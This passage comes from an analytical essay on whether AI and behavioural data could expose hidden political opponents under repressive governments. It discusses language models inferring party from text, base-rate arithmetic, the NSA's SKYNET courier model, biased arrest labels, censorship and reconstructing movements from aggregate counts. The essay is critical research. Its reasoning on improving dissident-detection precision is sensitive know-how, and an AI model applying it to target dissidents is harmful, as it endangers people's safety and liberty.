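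Studies of movement often assume people's politics instead of inferring them. *Experienced partisan segregation across patterns of mobility behavior in US cities* (2026) tracked where people in 11 American urban areas went between October 2016 and April 2017, to see how often supporters of different parties visited the same places. The researchers based each person's political label on the presidential election results where that person lived. This is reasonable for studying segregation, but it cannot show that movement reveals more about someone's politics than their address does, because the label is based on the address.

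A link between traits and movement across a population is also weak evidence about any one person. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) tested whether language models could predict where people would go next from their travel histories. Adding correct personal details about the traveller did not measurably improve accuracy. The test predicted movement from traits, so it does not rule out inferring traits from movement, but it is a reason for caution in applying population averages to individuals.

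Contacts can also reveal traits, because people tend to befriend others like themselves. Kosinski and colleagues cite a study that predicted sexual orientation from a person's position in a network of Facebook friends. A model that predicted political views only from contacts would assign people the views of their friends, so it would work best in like-minded circles and worst for someone who has quietly changed their mind.

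### What language models infer from ordinary conversation

People's writing reveals more about their politics than their movements do, even when they write about other subjects. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) reported that activity in non-political Reddit forums could very accurately predict users' declared ideology. Language models can now make such inferences without special training.

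Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 3,511 members of a debating website who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and on about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments had won approval in a forum for one side or the other. The model guessed a person's party from each of their texts separately and gave its confidence, and the researchers then combined its most confident guesses.

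They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two parties. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Using only texts on non-political subjects, the model scored 0.685 for the debaters and 0.799 for the Reddit users. Texts about religion, science and health were more useful than those about sport or fashion. The model also used cultural references that have become political, such as Taylor Swift and Tesla. Its least confident predictions were no better than chance.

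The model mostly beat chance and older software, but Lee and colleagues did not compare its scores with a guess from age, address and ethnicity. The model might have inferred where a writer lived from a post about church or farming, and predicted the party from the location. The scores also apply to people who had taken a side, in samples split evenly between the two sides. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may well do better with the same texts.

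A chatbot can infer a person's political views without being asked to. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT remarks from invented characters without stating their politics, and its answers followed the views the remarks implied. Invented characters may be easier to read than real people, though, because they were written with particular politics in mind.

### Models that join several kinds of data

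Adding a data source improves a prediction only if it contains information that the other sources lack. When Conway and Boxell added county and credit-report details to the purchase data, the AUC rose only from 0.904 to 0.910, presumably because purchases already reveal roughly where people live and how much they spend.

The most ambitious recent efforts to combine behavioural data describe places instead of people. *Earth AI* (2025), from Google, includes a foundation model of population behaviour (a general model that others can adapt to many tasks). The model combines maps, weather, air quality, search trends and data on how busy places are into a numerical summary of each region. Analysts can use these summaries to estimate or forecast local statistics, and can apply a model trained in the United States to Britain or Brazil. *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models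 with Urban Mobility* (2026) likewise uses movement data that the supplier had already combined into neighbourhood totals, with no individual tracks.

Models of this kind might help a government estimate which districts are discontented, if it had reliable figures on discontent from some districts to train them. They could not identify the discontented people within a district. A government with records on individuals could try to build a similar model to do that, but the published results for regions do not show how well it would work.

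### Party preference and opposition under repression

The political studies mostly predict which of two large, legal parties a person prefers. Party preference is common, and millions of people declare it on their profiles, in surveys or through donations, so researchers have plenty of examples to learn from. It also shapes ordinary behaviour. Americans can choose newspapers, charities and shops that suit their politics, and the models detect these choices.

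Organised opposition under repression is rare, and few of its members will identify themselves as such to researchers or the police. Their choice of newspapers and charities would have revealed them, but the state may have closed those organisations. A model trained on American shoppers would rely on choices that such people can't make.

Even a perfect measure of opinion would not identify the eight, because millions of people share their discontent without acting on it. Combining the two kinds of inference to look for small groups of discontented people who meet regularly, as the capability view might propose, would help, but less than it might appear. Suppose a city has 20,000 groups of eight that meet every week, and software correctly identifies the 30 per cent of adults who are discontented. If people chose their companions without regard to politics, only about one group in 15,000 would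 consist entirely of discontented people, so the search would produce one or two groups by chance.

But friends tend to share views. Suppose that in 6,000 of the groups, 80 per cent of members are discontented, and that nearly all the other discontented people are scattered among the remaining 14,000 groups. About 1,000 of the 6,000 groups would then consist entirely of discontented people. Most would be choirs, card-playing groups and families with similar opinions. The search would have ruled out 95 per cent of the groups, but the police would still have 8,000 people to investigate, even if the software made no mistakes about anyone's ties or views.

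None of these studies tests whether software can find a covert political group. The closest research is about crime. *Mobile Phone Data*, a survey of techniques, lists finding criminal relationships and identifying suspects by their calling patterns among the uses of call records. *A Systematic Review of Mobile Phone Data in Crime Applications* describes how researchers use the number and length of people's calls to build networks and separate strong ties from weak ones. Police can check a suspected gang against arrests, seized goods and court verdicts. A political group that has only talked leaves no such evidence, so an agency that found one might struggle to confirm it.

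### How one mistake spreads through a network

Associates of a known suspect are easier to find than a group of strangers, but one misidentified suspect can lead to many others being wrongly suspected. MPR News' *NSA tracks billions of cellphones daily* (2013) described CO-TRAVELER as able to reveal suspects through "guilt by cellphone-location association".

Suppose the police learn the name of one of the eight and look for phones that are often near hers. They may find the other seven, but they will also find the baker, who works downstairs on Thursday evenings. The baker's phone is regularly near the phones of all eight and of hundreds of customers, so on a map of ties the baker could look like the centre of the group. Doctors, taxi drivers and shopkeepers face the same risk, because their work brings them close to many people whose politics they know nothing about.

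Once the baker is under suspicion, the software can extend that suspicion to the baker's contacts, and then to their contacts. If everyone has 50 contacts, the first step reaches 50 more people and the second up to 2,450, although overlapping circles of friends would reduce the number. A stricter rule might flag only people with at least two contacts already under suspicion. But the baker's sister and brother-in-law are both contacts of their own children, so the rule could still flag the whole family.

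The error can then appear to confirm itself. Suppose an analyst reviewing the baker's file treats each suspicious contact as tripling the odds that the baker is involved. Five such contacts multiply the odds by 243. But if the software flagged all five only because they know the baker, the odds should not change. The analyst can notice this only if the file records why the software flagged each contact.

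## False alarms when the people sought are rare

The search for discontented groups described above left the police with 8,000 people to investigate, even though its software made no mistakes. Real software makes mistakes, and when the people sought are rare, even a low error rate produces far more wrong names than right ones.

### From error rates to precision

Call the base rate b, the recall r and the false positive rate f. In a population of N people, the software correctly flags r × b × N people and wrongly flags f × (1 − b) × N. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

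precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

This is Bayes' rule, which here gives the chance that someone belongs to the group once the software has flagged them.

The imaginary country described earlier has 10 million adults, 1,000 of whom organise an underground opposition, so b is 0.01 per cent. Suppose the software flags 90 per cent of the organisers and only 1 per cent of everyone else, which is better than any of the tests of political inference achieved. It flags 900 organisers and 99,990 other people, so precision is 0.89 per cent, or about one organiser in every 112 people flagged. In a city of a million adults, the same software would probably flag seven of the eight people above the bakery, along with about 10,000 other residents.

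Even if the software found all 1,000 organisers, precision would rise only to 0.99 per cent. With recall unchanged, for half its flags to be correct, it could flag no more than 900 of the 9,999,000 other adults, a false positive rate of about 0.009 per cent, or one person in 11,000. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the rate would have to be one in 100,000.

It is also hard to show that software is that accurate. Even if a test produced no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of people tested, as in the rare-match calculation by Lermen and colleagues. To show that the false-alarm rate was below 0.009 per cent, researchers would therefore need to test about 33,000 people known not to be organisers and get no false alarms.

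Organisers are still easier to find than terrorists. *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist* (Munk, 2017) reviews the literature on software meant to predict attacks. The error rates used here would give a ratio like the one in the title if the whole country contained only one terrorist. With 1,000 organisers, they give 111 false positives for every organiser correctly flagged.

### What each list could be used for

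For private disagreement, held by 30 per cent of adults, the same error rates give a very different result.

| | Organisers | People who privately disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the population | 1,000 | 3 million |
| Correct flags | 900 | 2.7 million |
| Wrong flags | 99,990 | 70,000 |
| Names on the list | 100,890 | 2.77 million |
| Precision | 0.89% | 97.5% |

The list of organisers is worthless as evidence against anyone on it. But it cuts the population to be searched by 99 per cent and misses only 100 of the organisers, so it could help an agency decide whose calls to listen to. The police could also question everyone on it. If each interview took half a day, 1,000 officers would finish in about ten weeks.

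Questioning everyone on the list of people who disagree with the government would take the same officers more than five years. The list would be more useful for penalties that software can apply, such as refusing people permits or government jobs. It would also help a ruler choose whom to trust, since only about 4 per cent of the people left off it disagree, compared with 30 per cent of all adults. It would be a poor way to find organisers, because only one name in 3,000 would be an organiser's, even if every organiser privately disagrees with the government.

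A 1 per cent false positive rate is also too optimistic for private opinions. Conway and Boxell's model classified about 82 per cent of donors correctly from their purchases, and donors are probably easier to classify than most people. If software were right about 82 per cent of people on each side, its list would grow to 3.7 million names, a third of them wrong.

### The SKYNET experiment

The NSA has tried a search of this kind for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides that Edward Snowden leaked, describes an experiment on about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan that had not travelled beyond that country and Afghanistan. The analysts ran a pattern search for phones whose owners behaved like a handful of known couriers, rather than tracing calls outwards from those couriers.

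For each phone, the software calculated 80 measures of travel, calling habits and contacts. Couriers, for example, connected to more masts than most people. The analysts had only seven examples to learn from, each a phone number paired with a SIM card. They set one pair aside, trained the software on the other six, and checked whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 randomly chosen phones. They did this for each of the seven pairs. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier.

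The NSA reported what share of the random phones each method would flag when set to miss half the couriers. The last column of the table applies those rates to all 55 million phones.

| Method | False positive rate | Wrong flags among 55 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 27.5 million |
| Similarity to the average courier, using all 80 measures | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest trained on known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 |
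| Random forest with extra training phones | 0.008% | 4,400 |

A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. To find the extra training phones, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, estimated that the lowest false-alarm rate would produce 15,000 wrong flags, but they applied that rate to Pakistan's whole population instead of the phones that the NSA scored.

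If software could find half of the 1,000 organisers with a false positive rate of 0.008 per cent, it would flag 500 organisers and only 800 other people. More than a third of those flagged would be organisers, which would seriously weaken the statistical view.

There is little evidence for that rate, however. In a sample of 100,000, 0.008 per cent is only eight phones, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The software found half of seven couriers, which is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 10 to 90 per cent. The seven pairs may also have belonged to fewer than seven people, in which case the software might have been recognising somebody's second phone.

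Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that the results would be "completely bullshit" if the NSA had tested the software on the records it was trained on. According to the slides, the analysts avoided that mistake by leaving each tested courier out of the training records. Ball's stronger objections are that seven examples are too few to learn from and that the software would overlook any terrorist who behaves differently from those seven. A search for dissidents would have the same weakness if the police had caught only one network.

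Grothoff and Porup add that the couriers came from a single connected group, while the random sample separated ordinary people from their friends and relatives. The couriers might therefore have stood out simply because they had contacts in the data. This objection holds only if the analysts measured people's contacts after drawing the sample. If they used each phone's full records, ordinary people would have kept their contacts too.

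When the NSA ran the software on all 55 million phones, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied to The Intercept (2015). He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other militant leaders, so he had travelled to see some of the same people the couriers did. In that sense the software did what the analysts had asked, but it could not distinguish a reporter from a courier by how they used their phones. A journalist who interviewed the eight people above the bakery could likewise look like a member of their group.

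The slide includes Zaidan's number in a terrorism database, so, as The Intercept points out, the government had apparently already opened a file on him. His case therefore doesn't show that the software changed anybody's mind about him.

### Whether the NSA ever relied on the score alone

Grothoff and Porup suggested that SKYNET may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. They acknowledged that they did not know whether analysts reviewed each profile or what happened to the people the software flagged. The NSA's own slides describe the results as preliminary.

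Another set of NSA slides on the programme, *SKYNET* (published in 2015), presents the courier model as one of many inputs. Others included frequent changes of handset, overnight trips, travelling companions, and being one or two contacts away from a known suspect. Under the heading "Human in the loop", the slides describe a person evaluating the travel reports and deciding which deserve attention. The slides show how the NSA intended the system to work, and it may have worked differently in practice.

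Couriers could also be worth tracking rather than killing straight away, because they could lead to more important targets. The Intercept notes that the CIA found bin Laden by using phone calling patterns to track one of his couriers. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used SKYNET's results. Zaidan later sued, arguing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed, but in 2018 a US federal judge found the link too speculative and dismissed his claim. No public evidence shows that a SKYNET score alone ever led to a strike, but secrecy would make such evidence hard to find.

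### Ranking people and starting from a suspect

An agency can rank people by score and work down from the top for as long as it has staff, rather than investigate everyone above a threshold. In the NSA's ranking of 55 million phones, six of the top 100 were already under surveillance, 46 times the 0.13 expected by chance. Among the top 500 there were 21, compared with 0.64 expected.

These results give some support to the capability view, but they don't establish the software's precision. A phone already under surveillance may not belong to a courier, and nobody reported what investigators learned about the other 479. It is also unclear from the slides whether the analysts removed the phones used for training, which were likely to be under surveillance and to score highly. The extra training phones had a mixed effect, making the software slightly worse on a measure that rewards placing the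 missing courier very near the top.

The accuracy of a ranked list still depends on the base rate. The phones under surveillance were about 13 times as common as organisers are in the imaginary country. If software beat chance by as much in that country as it did in the NSA's top 500, its top 500 would include one or two organisers. The police would have a manageable list, but almost nobody on it would be an organiser, and it would miss more than 99 per cent of the organisers.

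Starting from a known suspect raises the base rate. George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, told Grothoff and Porup that the same classifier would make fewer mistakes among people within two steps of known targets. Suppose the police already know one organiser, who has 50 contacts, each with 49 others, making 2,500 people within two steps. If 20 of them are organisers, the base rate is 0.8 per cent, 80 times the national rate. With 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, the software would flag 18 organisers and about 25 other people, a precision of 42 per cent.

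This is a strong reply to the statistical view, and Jonas and Harper accepted a version of it. But it reaches only 20 of the 1,000 organisers, and the police cannot use it on the eight above the bakery until they learn one of those eight names by other means.

### Combining signals and reviewing each flag

Bayes' rule has a simpler form for combining several pieces of evidence:

right flags : wrong flags = (b / (1 − b)) × (r / f)

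The last term is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more likely a signal is to flag an organiser than someone else. With 90 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate, it is 90. Combining several good signals can make a search accurate even if none of them is nearly perfect. If a second signal is equally good and its errors are independent, the two ratios multiply to 8,100, and the search flags 810 organisers and about 1,000 other people. A third such signal would leave 729 organisers and about ten other people, so 99 per cent of the list would be right.

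Independence is hard to achieve, however, because one innocent habit can trigger several signals. A nurse who works nights travels at unusual hours, switches off her phone during the day and often meets the same few colleagues. All three patterns come from her shifts, but an analyst might treat them as separate grounds for suspicion.

The same problem arises when someone reviews the flags. In the next table, the first stage has flagged 900 organisers and 99,990 other people. The reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the organisers in every row. The rows differ only in how many of the other people the reviewer mistakes for organisers.

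| Innocent people who also fool the reviewer | Right names left | Wrong names left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 10% | 810 | 9,999 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 810 | 49,995 | 1.6% |
| 100% (the same errors) | 810 | 99,990 | 0.8% |

In the last row, reviewing the flags makes the results worse, because the reviewer dismisses 90 real organisers and no innocent people. Adding more stages would not necessarily solve the problem. If 5,000 innocent people cannot be told apart from organisers in any record, precision cannot rise above about 15 per cent unless the search also drops organisers who look like them.

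In European countries, software compares air passengers' booking data with watch lists and with patterns such as needlessly long and expensive routes, and officials must review every match before anyone acts on it. According to the European Commission (2020), the software picked out 0.59 per cent of all passengers in 2019, and after review officials passed 0.11 per cent of all passengers to the police or other authorities. They rejected about four in five matches that year and about five in six in 2018. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), says at least five in six matches were incorrect in both years, which is slightly too high for 2019.

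Human review clearly removed many false alarms, but some were probably easy to spot. If a passenger shares a name with somebody on a watch list, a date of birth can show that they are different people. Someone whose journey looks odd is harder to clear, because the official may find it odd for the same reason that the software flagged it. The figures do not separate these two kinds of match, and the passengers whom officials passed on after review were not necessarily guilty. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, attributes the high error rate to the rarity of the people sought. It also cites an opinion by the court's Advocate General that human review is effective only if the reviewer can understand why the software flagged someone.

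AI makes a second stage much cheaper. Lermen and colleagues paid between one and four dollars for each search by an AI agent. At that price, reviewing all 100,890 flags would cost roughly $100,000 to $400,000, which almost any state could afford. This weakens Jonas and Harper's argument that false leads would exhaust investigators.

A second-stage review by an AI improves precision less if the AI reads the same records as the first program. The nurse's movements would look just as odd the second time, though an AI that knew about hospital shifts might clear her. An AI that could read messages or listen to calls would have new evidence, and its errors might be nearly independent of the first stage's. The state could then search behavioural traces first and have the AI spy only on the people flagged. This is the most plausible solution to the base-rate problem under the capability view, but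 it works only if the organisers discuss their plans where the state can hear them.

### What a wrong name costs

Whether a list is accurate enough depends on what its user gains from a right name and loses from a wrong one. If p is the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a right name and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, it is worth acting when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

C is small for a bank checking card payments. In *How to Not Catch Terrorists*, Schneier (2007) says a false alarm leads to a phone call that takes a few minutes and that customers hardly resent. Banks can therefore act on many alarms that turn out to be false.

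Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as a very serious harm. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If C is ten times B, p must be above 91 per cent. Software that correctly flagged 900 people could then flag only about 90 innocent people, or one in 111,000. Ball made a similar objection to SKYNET, telling Grothoff and Porup that a "probable terrorist" score is nowhere near proof beyond reasonable doubt.

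A democratic police force can accept much lower precision when it is only deciding whom to look at next. European border authorities tolerate a system in which most matches are wrong, provided a person checks each one. In the passenger case, the Court of Justice of the European Union also barred self-learning AI from this advance screening. Such safeguards fail if officers follow the computer against their own judgement. A column in BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, describes how Alvi Choudhury spent ten hours in an English police cell after an algorithm wrongly identified him as a suspect. The officers later admitted they had known before the interview that he was the wrong man.

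A repressive state may care little about the people it wrongly accuses. Questioning everyone on the list of 100,890 names would be worthwhile if the state thought finding one organiser justified questioning more than 111 innocent people. If the state also wants to frighten the public, it may even benefit from wrong names, in which case no list would be too inaccurate to use. The mass flagging of people in Xinjiang suggests that some governments accept large numbers of wrong names.

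Even a ruler indifferent to injustice has reason to avoid errors. People who have done nothing may come to hate the government for treating them as enemies. If questioning turned one in 100 of the 99,990 innocent people into an organiser, the opposition would gain about 1,000 members, more than the 900 the search found.

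## How fear and censorship change the data

An error rate measured this year reliably predicts next year's only if people keep behaving the same way, and under a government that punishes dissent they may not. The eight people above the bakery post nothing about their campaign, and neighbours who would never join one may also be careful about what they say. Fear can therefore change the records of both opponents and bystanders, making it harder for the police to tell them apart.

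### Why rulers misjudge their own support

In 1998 the economist Ronald Wintrobe described the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less willing they are to say anything that might displease him, so he knows less about what they think and has more reason to feel insecure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist leader, who stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 apparently expecting support. The crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

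Gehlbach and colleagues turned the dilemma into a mathematical model. In it, the public always shows support for a popular ruler, and shows support for an unpopular one with a probability q, which rises with repression. If p is the chance that the ruler is popular, judged before the public shows anything, then the chance after a show of support is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose p is 40 per cent. In a mild regime, where q is 10 per cent, a cheering crowd raises the chance that the ruler is popular to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime, where q is 90 per cent, it raises the chance to only 43 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

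A ruler can survive this ignorance. A very repressive state already pays its security forces, so using them costs little more, and in the model its ruler mobilises them against a threat that may not exist. Rulers of moderately repressive states sometimes gamble that public support is sincere, and they can be wrong, as Ceaușescu was. The model therefore partly supports the repression view, because force can substitute for information.

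People who dislike a government often support it in public, which Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, called preference falsification. In his model, each person weighs the rewards of taking a side, which grow with the number of people already on it, against the discomfort of lying. Someone who privately opposes the government will therefore join the opposition only once it looks large enough. The opposition also sees this public support and may underestimate its own strength. Kuran used this to explain why some revolutions surprise even their leaders.

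Suppose 100 people all want the government gone but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. The first will protest alone. The second and third each need two others, the fourth needs three, and so on up to the hundredth, who needs 99. Only the first person protests. If the second becomes slightly braver and needs just one other protester, that person joins, then the third, and eventually all 100, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed. Software that measured everyone's private opinions perfectly could not distinguish these two situations unless it also measured courage.

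Kuran's main example is Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon replace him, privately told associates that the Shah would put down the unrest. East Germany changed just as abruptly. According to Lohmann, it had no mass demonstrations between 1953 and 1989, and then more than 300,000 people marched in Leipzig in one day.

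AI might ease the dilemma if it could infer people's opinions from their private behaviour instead of their public displays, but it would first have to learn how opposition appears in the records.

### Learning from arrests

A police force training software to detect dissent would probably take its examples of opponents from arrest files, so the software would learn to recognise the kind of people the police had already noticed.

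Suppose the police in the imaginary country with 1,000 organisers have arrested 100 of them, mostly students, because the police watch the universities. The training data label the other 900 as loyal citizens. A program that correctly flagged all 1,000 would appear to have a precision of 10 per cent, because the files would show 900 of its flags as mistakes. A program that flagged only the 100 people already arrested would appear perfect, so an agency that relied on these scores would choose it over the program that found all 1,000.

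The damage depends on how the police chose whom to arrest. If the 100 were a random sample of the organisers, the software would underestimate everybody's chance of being one by the same factor of ten, but it could still rank people in the right order. But police tend to make more arrests in the places they search most. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that this kind of bias can reinforce itself. Suppose two districts have 500 organisers each, and the police spend 90 per cent of their time in the first. About 90 per cent of arrests will happen there, the software will rate that district as more dangerous, and the police will have a reason to keep spending their time there.

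Farrell and colleagues accept that democracies have biased software too, but say that people there can protest and seek redress. In an autocracy, few people dare to complain, and officials who share the software's biases are unlikely to notice anything wrong. They therefore expect machine learning to strengthen rulers' illusions about their societies. Farrell and colleagues did not test this argument, which Farrell (2023) later described as a set of "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*.

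Officials can also falsify the records. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) note in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that local officials may suppress alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. Software trained on those codes would learn to classify aggrieved depositors as a health risk. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model of dictatorship that suggests why a ruler may not hear about such problems. In the model, repression makes losing power worse for the ruler, who therefore values loyalty over competence in subordinates, and this makes bad decisions more likely.

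### Learning from censored text

Censorship removes many of the examples that software could use to learn to recognise dissent. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, measured one effect by comparing word embeddings, which represent a word's meaning as numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. They trained one set on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which is uncensored but regularly blocked in China. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history.

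Eddie Yang, a political scientist, then tested whether censorship makes AI worse at censoring. According to Farrell, Yang used a real model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million Weibo posts. He reports in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the AI's accuracy falls as repression increases, especially during political crises. An earlier summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) attributes this to people revealing their true preferences in a crisis. The AI has learned from what people say when they are being careful, so it is least accurate during a crisis, when a government most needs it.

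Adding more censored posts hardly improved the model, but adding Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects improved it significantly, because they contained political language that people avoided on Weibo. Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is more sceptical about foreign data in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*. Law points out that people in China often discuss politics in a different style from users of Western platforms, and cites research which found that foreign data do not make up for the bias in censored data. The two accounts are compatible if foreign posts correct only part of that bias.

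Yang's experiment is good evidence that repression can damage a model's training data, but only indirect evidence about the search for the eight, because it tested whether software could recognise forbidden posts rather than hidden opponents. Software that censors poorly may still be useful for surveillance. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) found a notable gap between automated and human censorship decisions in China, and concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users at scale and sorting information. Such profiles could help officials decide whom to watch, even if the software often misjudges individual posts.

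### Searches and reading after the Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013 gave researchers a chance to study how people behave when they learn about surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) examined traffic between January 2012 and August 2014 to English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as terrorism. Penney chose the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Using an interrupted time series, Penney estimated the level and trend of traffic before the disclosures and checked whether either changed afterwards.

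Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary of the study, reports that traffic dropped by nearly 30 per cent, and by more for the subjects that survey respondents considered most sensitive. The size of the drop is open to dispute. *Recent research* (2017), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, points out that the data covered only desktop computers while readers were gradually moving to phones. Penney's method can account for a steady decline in desktop traffic, but less easily for one that speeds up. The *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), a court declaration about a later version of the analysis, calls Penney's model "deeply flawed", whether applied to the combined traffic of 48 articles or to each article separately.

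Search data provide separate evidence of a smaller effect. Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data from 11 countries on 282 search terms that people had rated for sensitivity. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, describes the result as a small but definite change in the United States, where searches for words that might interest the government decreased slightly while total searches kept growing. Penney also cites Sören Preibusch's study of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which found that people's privacy behaviour changed immediately but the changes "faded quickly".

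These studies suggest that news of surveillance can change what people read and search for, at least briefly. They are a limited guide to behaviour under a repressive government, because few Americans risked arrest for reading encyclopedia articles. People at greater risk may change their behaviour more. But if they have been cautious for years, researchers have no earlier, freer period to compare with their current behaviour.

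The harm such caution does to a search for dissidents depends on who becomes cautious. Suppose 40 per cent of organisers and 4 per cent of other people read a foreign news site. Reading it is then ten times as common among organisers, which makes it a useful signal. If 30 per cent of the readers in each group stop, the figures fall to 28 and 2.8 per cent. Fewer organisers can then be found this way, but reading the site is still ten times as common among them. If instead organisers are the first to stop, and only 3 per cent of each group still read the site, the signal is worthless. Penney's traffic totals did not show who had stopped reading, so they could not be used to tell these cases apart.

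Caution can also move people's behaviour from one kind of record to another. In a Pew Research Center survey after the disclosures, about a third of the Americans who had heard of them said they had changed their internet or phone habits. Some 14 per cent said they were talking more in person instead of by phone. This removes calls from the phone operator's records but may add meetings to the location data.

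### Records that fear changes less

Behavioural traces are harder to falsify than speech. People can praise the government insincerely in a moment, but they still have to sleep somewhere, get to work and buy food, and their phones connect to nearby masts whatever their opinions.

Repression can even improve some kinds of AI. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) describes research by the Harvard economist David Yang and colleagues, who found that Chinese facial-recognition firms gained an advantage from the huge amounts of surveillance data they received while developing software for local police. Fear does little to distort this kind of data, because a frightened person still has the same face and the police can check a match against identity records. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings, though,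 like proponents of the statistical view, they are doubtful about finding unknown ones.

Fear probably reduces the accuracy of disposition inference more than that of re-identification, because an accurate record of what someone did can still give a false impression of what they think. If a civil servant goes to a loyalty rally to avoid trouble at work, her phone correctly records where she was, but software may wrongly classify her as a government supporter.

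Caution can attract attention, and the authorities in Xinjiang have treated avoiding phones as suspicious. But caution is weaker evidence that someone is an organiser when more people who are not organisers are also cautious. Suppose half of all organisers have unusual gaps in their phone records. If only 1 per cent of other people have such gaps, the gaps are 50 times as common among organisers. If fear raises that 1 per cent to 25 per cent, they are only twice as common. A government that frightens the whole population therefore makes its real opponents harder to identify by their caution.

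Conversations with chatbots might reveal opinions that people hide in public. Someone may ask a chatbot about a banned book or a strike without wanting anyone else to know, and language models can infer political views even from text on other subjects. A state with access to those conversations could have much better evidence than public posts provide, but only if people believe the conversations are private. Searches and encyclopedia reading also felt private until 2013, and some people apparently became more careful once they learned otherwise. Law describes a WeChat user in China whose private joke about Xi Jinping and immortality never reached the colleague it was meant for. People who have seen messages disappear may well be just as careful with a chatbot.

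### Whether better models can overcome bad labels

Language models need fewer labelled examples than older software. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that these models could be used to identify political dissent at scale after seeing only a few samples. Text from around the world contains plenty of criticism of governments, so a model trained on it may recognise the kinds of criticism that local censors have removed from users' posts. This weakens the objection that repression leaves AI with nothing to learn from.

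Foreign text has its own problems. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, report that governments' control of the media also affects the models. Yang, in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not be enough to solve the problem. Anastasopoulos and Lian agree, arguing that dissidents are rare, citizens adapt and officials distort the data. Their argument about rarity is too strong, since a second, independent source of evidence can remove most false alarms. Their other two points are harder to answer. If people change their behaviour, a more powerful model trained on old records may only learn the old behaviour more precisely. If it is trained on arrest files, it may only get better at predicting whom the police would arrest.

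Testing a model requires accurate labels, even if the model was trained without arrest files. Investigators could try to get them by checking people at random, but with one organiser in every 10,000 adults, they would have to investigate about 10,000 people to expect to find one. The answers people give under questioning might also be false, because organisers have good reason to deny everything and frightened people sometimes confess to things they have not done.

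## What differential privacy hides and what it leaves visible

Most of the searches described so far need records of individuals. To protect their customers, phone operators and app companies often release only counts, such as the number of phones at each mast every half hour, but researchers have recovered information about individuals from plain counts. Differential privacy can prevent this by adding random noise to the counts, though enough noise to hide one person may be too little to hide a meeting, and is almost always too little to hide a crowd.

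### Rebuilding people's movements from counts

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, tried to reconstruct individual paths from counts alone. Their records covered 100,000 customers of a mobile operator and 15,500 users of an app in a large Chinese city. They reduced these to the number of people at each of more than 8,000 masts every half hour, and kept the original records only to check their results.

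Their software links people's locations from one half hour to the next. If a mast has three phones at 2:00 and three at 2:30 in the morning, they are probably the same three, because most people are asleep. During the day, the software predicts where people will be next if they keep moving in the same direction at the same speed. For each half hour, it matches people to places in the way that best fits these night and day patterns overall. It then joins one day's paths to the next day's by comparing how often each path visits each mast, since most people keep returning to a few places.

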